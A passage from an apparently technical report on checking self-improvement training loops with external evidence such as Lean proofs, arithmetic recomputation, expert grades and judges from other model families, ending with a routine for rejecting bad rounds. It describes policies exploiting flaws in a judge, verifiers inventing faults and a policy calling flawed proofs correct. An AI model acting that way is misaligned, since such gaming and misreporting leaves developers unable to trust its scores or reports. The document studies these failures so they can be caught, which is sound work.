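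### Training a model to check itself

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic view comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, in two ways on the same mathematics problems. One version of each model received a reward for each correct answer. The other received a reward only for correctly judging whether its own solution was right.

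Learning to check solutions also made the models better at solving problems. The table gives their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after each kind of training, and after training that alternated between the two.

| Model | Trained to solve (%) | Trained to check (%) | Alternating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

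The models trained to check also wrote shorter solutions. The 7B model used about a quarter as much text as the version trained to solve, though it scored lower on one competition, AIME 2025 (11.7 percent against 18.1). In another test, Chen and colleagues planted mistakes in partial solutions and had the 7B models continue them. The version trained to check reached the right answer much more often than either the original model or the version trained to solve.

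Checking improved as well, including on another model's solutions. After training, the accuracy of the smallest model's verdicts rose from 45.6 to 62.3 percent, and the 7B model's rose from 64.5 to 69.5 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve checking correspondingly. This fits the two smaller models, but the 7B model reached 68.8 percent after learning only to solve, almost as high as after learning to check.

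During training, a program compared the final answer in each of the model's solutions with the reference answer in the dataset and labeled the solution right or wrong. The reward depended on whether the model's verdict on the solution matched this label. The training also used the labels to discard problems that the model never solved and to balance right and wrong solutions in each batch. "Self-verify" means that the model checks its own solutions, even though the labels come from outside the model.

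The two-worlds argument therefore doesn't apply to the experiment, since the labels would differ between a world where a solution is right and one where it is wrong. If the model always overlooked "each", the label for \$42 would be "wrong", and training would discourage the mistake. So the experiment refutes the claim that models can't learn to check their own work, but it doesn't show that they could learn this from their own verdicts.

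The trained model can then check solutions to new problems without an answer key, so outside information can keep helping after training ends. But verdicts that are right 62 to 70 percent of the time are far from reliable. Training also rewarded only the verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models' reasons for their verdicts became sounder. Chen and colleagues tested only small models, and only on mathematics.

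### What "cannot" means

A certificate has to give a reason to believe that the accepted answers are right, including those on which the judge never changes its verdict. Higher average accuracy is not enough. Accuracy can rise as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, which many models do on many tasks. Models can also remove inconsistent errors by voting, and find others by asking a different kind of question. But none of these methods measures how many errors remain among the answers that pass every check.

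After three rounds of the ten-round example, 85.4 percent of the policy's answers are right and 14.3 percent are blind-spot errors. If the blind-spot answers were right instead and the model behaved exactly as before, accuracy would be 99.7 percent. The judge would still write the same rationales, accept the same 90.5 percent of answers, and give them the same scores. An engineer with no information from outside the loop therefore can't tell which accuracy is the real one.

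## Checking the loop with evidence from outside it

An engineer who had the right answers to 200 of those problems could easily tell an accuracy of 85.4 percent from one of 99.7 percent. The answers would be an external check, a test whose result doesn't depend on the judgment of the model being trained. Most external checks are only partly independent, because a model still selects what to submit to them or interprets the result.

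### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and no language model can influence the result. But Lean can check only formal proofs, and policies usually write in ordinary prose, so the check depends on translating that prose into Lean.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label the steps of prose proofs as training data for judges. A Claude model wrote each step in prose and again in Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. Steps before the first failure were labeled correct, and the failing step and those after it were labeled incorrect. A second model call separated mathematical errors from notation errors. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 steps, all labeled without human annotation.

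Lean's acceptances were more trustworthy than its rejections. Before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 audited a sample of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labeled "correct", but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled "incorrect". Often the mathematics was sound and only the Lean version had failed. The researchers removed the categories of failure where this was most common, but in the two largest remaining categories, the auditor still considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound. The auditor was also a language model and may have missed real errors, but a failed formalization is still weak evidence of a mistake. Acceptances can also be wrong, because Lean checks only the formal step, and a model judges whether that step matches the prose.

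The labels were useful despite this noise. On Hard2Verify, the benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 72.8 percent after training on these labels and 63.1 percent after training on PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels. On the shorter solutions in ProcessBench, the judge trained on human labels scored higher, at 83.0 against 74.9. The two collections contain different kinds of solution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

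Running Lean takes little compute. The main limitation is coverage, since about 40 percent of the 17,800 theorems dropped out during the process, and most subjects have no formal statements to check.

### Running code and recomputing arithmetic

Python applies to far more problems than Lean, but it checks less. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that, for each step of a candidate solution, writes an analysis and a short script to test the step, reads the script's output, and then gives its verdict.

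The training labels also rely on outside information, namely the known answer to each problem. Starting from each step, another model tried 32 to 128 times to finish the solution and reach that answer. A step counted as good if the success rate after it was at least 80 percent of the rate before it. Zhao and colleagues then dropped every solution on which a language model disagreed with any of these labels, about 51 percent of the solutions. Like the majority rule for GSM8K rationales described earlier, this filter can also remove correct labels when the model misjudges a step.

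Running the code helped only slightly when the judge also had a written analysis. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 60.0 with neither analysis nor code and 79.3 with the written analysis alone. Adding a script without running it gave 79.9, and running it gave 80.5. Without a written analysis, running the code helped more, raising the score from 61.5 to 66.5.

The likely reason is that the judge still writes the script that the independent interpreter runs. A judge that overlooks "each" in the cable problem will write a script that takes 20 percent off \$10, and Python will return \$8. Code is a much stronger check when the tests come from elsewhere, such as a suite that programmers wrote before the loop began. Even then, the tests cover only the behavior the programmers thought to test.

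A narrower check is to recompute the arithmetic in a finished solution. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, built a self-improvement loop around this idea, called Verified Self-Improvement. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K problems per round, and trained on those that met four conditions:

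1. The final answer matches the known one.
2. A program finds the calculations in the text and recomputes them, and at least 80 percent are right.
3. No named quantity changes sharply between distant steps without explanation.
4. Counts are whole numbers and not negative.

The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test problems, in percent, for this rule and three simpler ones.

| Solutions kept for training | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
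|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, at random | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Those with the most common answer | 80.5 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| Those with the right answer | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Those that met all four conditions | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

Accuracy stopped improving after the third round with answer-only filtering, but with all four conditions it rose in every round and ended 5.2 points higher. The gain carried over to MATH-500, a set of harder problems that the model hadn't trained on. Accuracy there rose from 45.5 to 51.2 percent with all four conditions, compared with 46.2 percent for answer-only filtering.

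In the first round, the extra conditions rejected about 34 percent of the solutions with correct answers. Zhang calls these lucky guesses, though a slip that doesn't affect the answer would also fail the check. The results come from one model and apparently one training run per rule. Repeated tests of the same model differed by one or two points, which is less than the final gap. The model also had to finish each answer within 2,048 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write solutions that fit.

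The checks take about ten minutes of processor time per round, but they let several kinds of error through. A solution with five calculations can contain a wrong one and still pass, with 80 percent correct. Solutions in which the program finds no calculation pass the arithmetic check automatically. In the first round, these made up about 22 percent of the solutions with right answers. Above all, the program can't check whether a calculation is the right one to make. The wrong solution to the cable problem contains no arithmetic error, so only the answer key rules it out.

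### Human labels and verifiers trained on them

People can notice that a solution has misread the question, but they disagree about where an argument goes wrong, and their time is expensive. Pandit and colleagues' experts averaged more than two and a half hours on each olympiad-level solution.

A developer can pay experts to assess things that a program can't measure. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics for *AdvancedMathBench*, separating fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62 percent of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3 percent of them, but rejected only 55.1 percent for reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. The researchers selected proofs that are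 hard to judge, so error rates would probably be lower on ordinary ones.

When human grades are limited, developers can train a verifier on them to grade more work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for proofs. Experts graded model-written proofs of contest problems, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to those with fundamental flaws. The verifier, which this report calls a judge, learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade.

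With reward only for the grade, the verifier could correctly mark down a flawed proof while inventing the faults. So experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, trained on those grades. It checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the grade. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

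where $s$ is the expert's grade, $s'$ the verifier's, $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the analysis follows the required format, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's score. A verifier that gives the right grade for an imaginary fault can now earn nothing.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. But the meta-verifier produced both the reward and these quality scores, so some of the rise may come only from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

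The verifier then served as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs and assesses them itself. The proof's grade counts for 76 percent of the policy's reward and the self-assessment for 24 percent. A policy that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. Before this training, the policy tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

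As the policy improved, the verifier needed grades for new and harder proofs. Experts supplied them at first, with the verifier's analyses as an aid. In the last two training rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
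3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade survive this check, the proof receives that grade.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof receives full marks. The procedure discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

This should catch invented faults and faults the verifier detects only occasionally. But if the verifier misses a fault every time, the proof gets full marks, and training on it makes the next verifier more likely to accept the same fault. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic grades agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figure.

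Experts returned for the final test to grade the policy's best proofs for three competitions. The policy fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 of 120 points, compared with 90 for the best human participant. These grades are external evidence, unlike some of the paper's other results, which rely on the verifier's scores.

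The competitions provide less evidence about the verifier. Only 20 problems were fully solved, and each of their proofs passed all 64 automatic checks. Even if every proof that passed in the competitions was right, up to 14 percent of the proofs that pass in general could be wrong, at 95 percent confidence.

Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a judge whose reward depends more directly on human work. Their meta-verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, compares the judge's analysis with an expert's notes on the same proof, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7 percent of the time. The same model rejected only 38.7 percent of invalid proofs when it had to judge them alone. On 94 held-out proofs, the trained judge rejected 72.1 percent of the invalid ones when its reasons were rewarded and 67.3 percent when only its verdict was, a difference of fewer than five proofs.

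The final judge makes eight passes and accepts a proof only if all eight do. With this rule, it rejected 85 percent of invalid proofs, up from 77 percent, and accepted 79.4 percent of valid ones, down from 81.4 percent. If the errors had varied randomly from pass to pass, the judge would have rejected almost every invalid proof and accepted only 19 percent of the valid ones. The passes evidently repeated each other's verdicts most of the time, even though the judge was trained on expert notes.

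### A model from another family

The easiest outside check is a model from a different company. It needs no labels and requires only one more call, but it helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, as did highly accurate models from different companies. A judge that shares a mistake marks it as correct, so judges consistently overestimated models weaker than themselves.

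Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in judges that compare two answers. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes contain about as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

uncorrelated judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three together count as $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.56)$, or 1.4 judges. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the three leading judges still had the more accurate majority, with 93.3 percent against 91.5 for the mixed group, so a developer shouldn't choose judges for independence alone.

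Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that specialized decision models and general language models made correlated errors, and that the correlation persisted with each vendor's more capable models.

By *LeanPRM*'s labels, three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol all misjudged the same 26 of its 200 test proofs. Their error rates were 20 to 28 percent, so if their mistakes were independent, all four would be expected to misjudge fewer than one proof in common. Some of the labels may be wrong, since the audit found that Lean's rejections include sound steps. Agreement among the models can't show whether they share a mistake or the label is wrong.

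In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviews by the model that wrote the work and by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. It then reviewed the work, either in the original conversation or in a new one. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed it.

Claude did little better in a fresh conversation, with an F1 score of 28.6 percent, than in the original one, where it scored 27.1 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 percent, which wasn't significantly better than Claude in a fresh conversation. But the two models found partly different errors. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (57 percent), compared with 64 (43 percent) for two fresh Claude reviews combined.

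This doesn't prove that variety was the cause, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On 29 of the 30 pieces, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The measurements are also rough. Three rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. A program credited findings partly by matching Korean keywords, although most of Claude's reviews in the main comparison were in English.

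The two reviewers missed 65 of the same errors, compared with the 54 expected if their misses had been independent. A second model is therefore worth its small cost for finding errors, but its approval adds little assurance. Its disagreements are more useful because at least one of the two models must be wrong, and a person can check the case.

### Deciding whether to accept a round

A developer can combine these checks into a routine, run before training starts and again after every round.

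1. Set aside problems with external labels or answers, and never use them to filter, train, or tune prompts. Include some unlike the training material, since accuracy can fall there while it rises on familiar problems.
2. Have the current policy answer these problems. Record the share of answers that the judge accepts and the share that the external check accepts.
3. Draw a random sample of rationales that reached the right verdict, and have people mark the unsound ones.
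4. Give the judge known errors, mixed with right answers to reveal false alarms. Some should be invented and others should be mistakes that the model itself made and the external check caught.
5. Accept the round if the external score hasn't clearly fallen below its best earlier value and the difference between the two scores hasn't clearly widened. Otherwise stop and return to the last accepted model.

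The fourth step includes the model's own mistakes because Jin and colleagues found that a model can be especially likely to accept them. Testing the judge only on invented errors could overstate its accuracy.

The sample size for the third step follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.03^2} \approx 384.2$$

Here $p$ is the expected share of flawed rationales, $d$ the margin of error, and $z$ the value for 95 percent confidence. If about 10 percent are flawed, 385 rationales give an estimate within 3 percentage points. If the share is nearer 40 percent, as in some of Lai and colleagues' audits, the same sample gives a margin of about 5 points, and narrowing it to 3 would take 1,025 rationales. Comparing two rounds takes larger samples, because with 385 rationales from each, a rise from 10 to 13 percent could easily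 be chance.

At three minutes per rationale, the audit takes about 19 hours. If each rationale took two and a half hours, as the olympiad solutions did, the audit would take more than 960 hours. A developer might then audit only 100 rationales and accept a margin of error of 6 points.

Suppose that the routine gives these results on 1,000 held-out problems.

| | Judge accepts (%) | External check accepts (%) | Difference (points) |
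|---|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| After round 4 | 93 | 81 | 12 |

The judge's score has risen and the external score has fallen. To check whether the fall could be due to chance, the developer counts the problems whose result changed. If 70 went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the net loss is 40 problems. The standard error is about $\sqrt{70 + 30} = 10$, so the loss is four times the standard error and almost certainly real. The developer should reject round 4 even though the judge's score rose.

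The next step is to read the answers on which the judge and the external check disagree. At least 120 of the answers that the judge accepted after round 4 failed the external check. If many of these are right, perhaps in a format that the checking program can't read, the external check needs repair. If they are wrong in similar ways, the policy has probably learned to exploit a flaw in the judge. The developer can then train the judge on such answers, labeled as wrong, which is how researchers repaired the judges that accepted empty answers. Any held-out problems used for this training no longer belong in the held-out set.

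Comparing each round only with the one before would miss a slow decline. In the ten-round example, accuracy falls by about 0.7 points per round after its peak, too little to detect with 1,000 problems. By round 10 the total loss is 5 points, which a comparison with the best round would reveal. Sometimes the external score stops improving, as it did in rounds 3 to 5 of Zhang's loop with answer-only filtering. A plateau is a good reason not to run another round, though it doesn't prove harm.

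The audit results can also worsen while the external score holds steady. In that case the developer can keep the new policy but should not train the next judge on the new rationales. Each decision fits the loop a little more closely to the held-out problems, so a long-running loop needs new problems from time to time.

### Work without an external check

No program can determine which of two short stories is better, and two readers who disagree may both have good reasons. The developer can still ask readers to compare stories from the original model and the latest one, without telling them which is which or what the judge preferred. If they increasingly prefer the original model's stories while the judge's score rises, the loop has moved away from what those readers want, though other readers might want something else.

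Programs can check some parts of this work, including word limits, quotations and the code behind figures. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues expect their method to extend to tasks that are only partly checkable, with test suites or simulators in place of Lean. But a policy can improve on the checkable parts while the rest gets worse, and an external score based on the checkable parts would still rise along with the judge's score.

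Research judgment can be checked against how the research turns out, but it may take years of work to learn whether a question was worth pursuing, long after the loop has finished. A developer could test the judge on old proposals with known outcomes, but only if the outcomes are more recent than the model's training data, since the judge might otherwise remember them instead of predicting them.

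If even this is impossible, the two-worlds argument applies in full, and more rounds can't show that the earlier ones worked. A cautious developer would run few rounds, keep the original model, and describe any gain only as a higher score from the judge.
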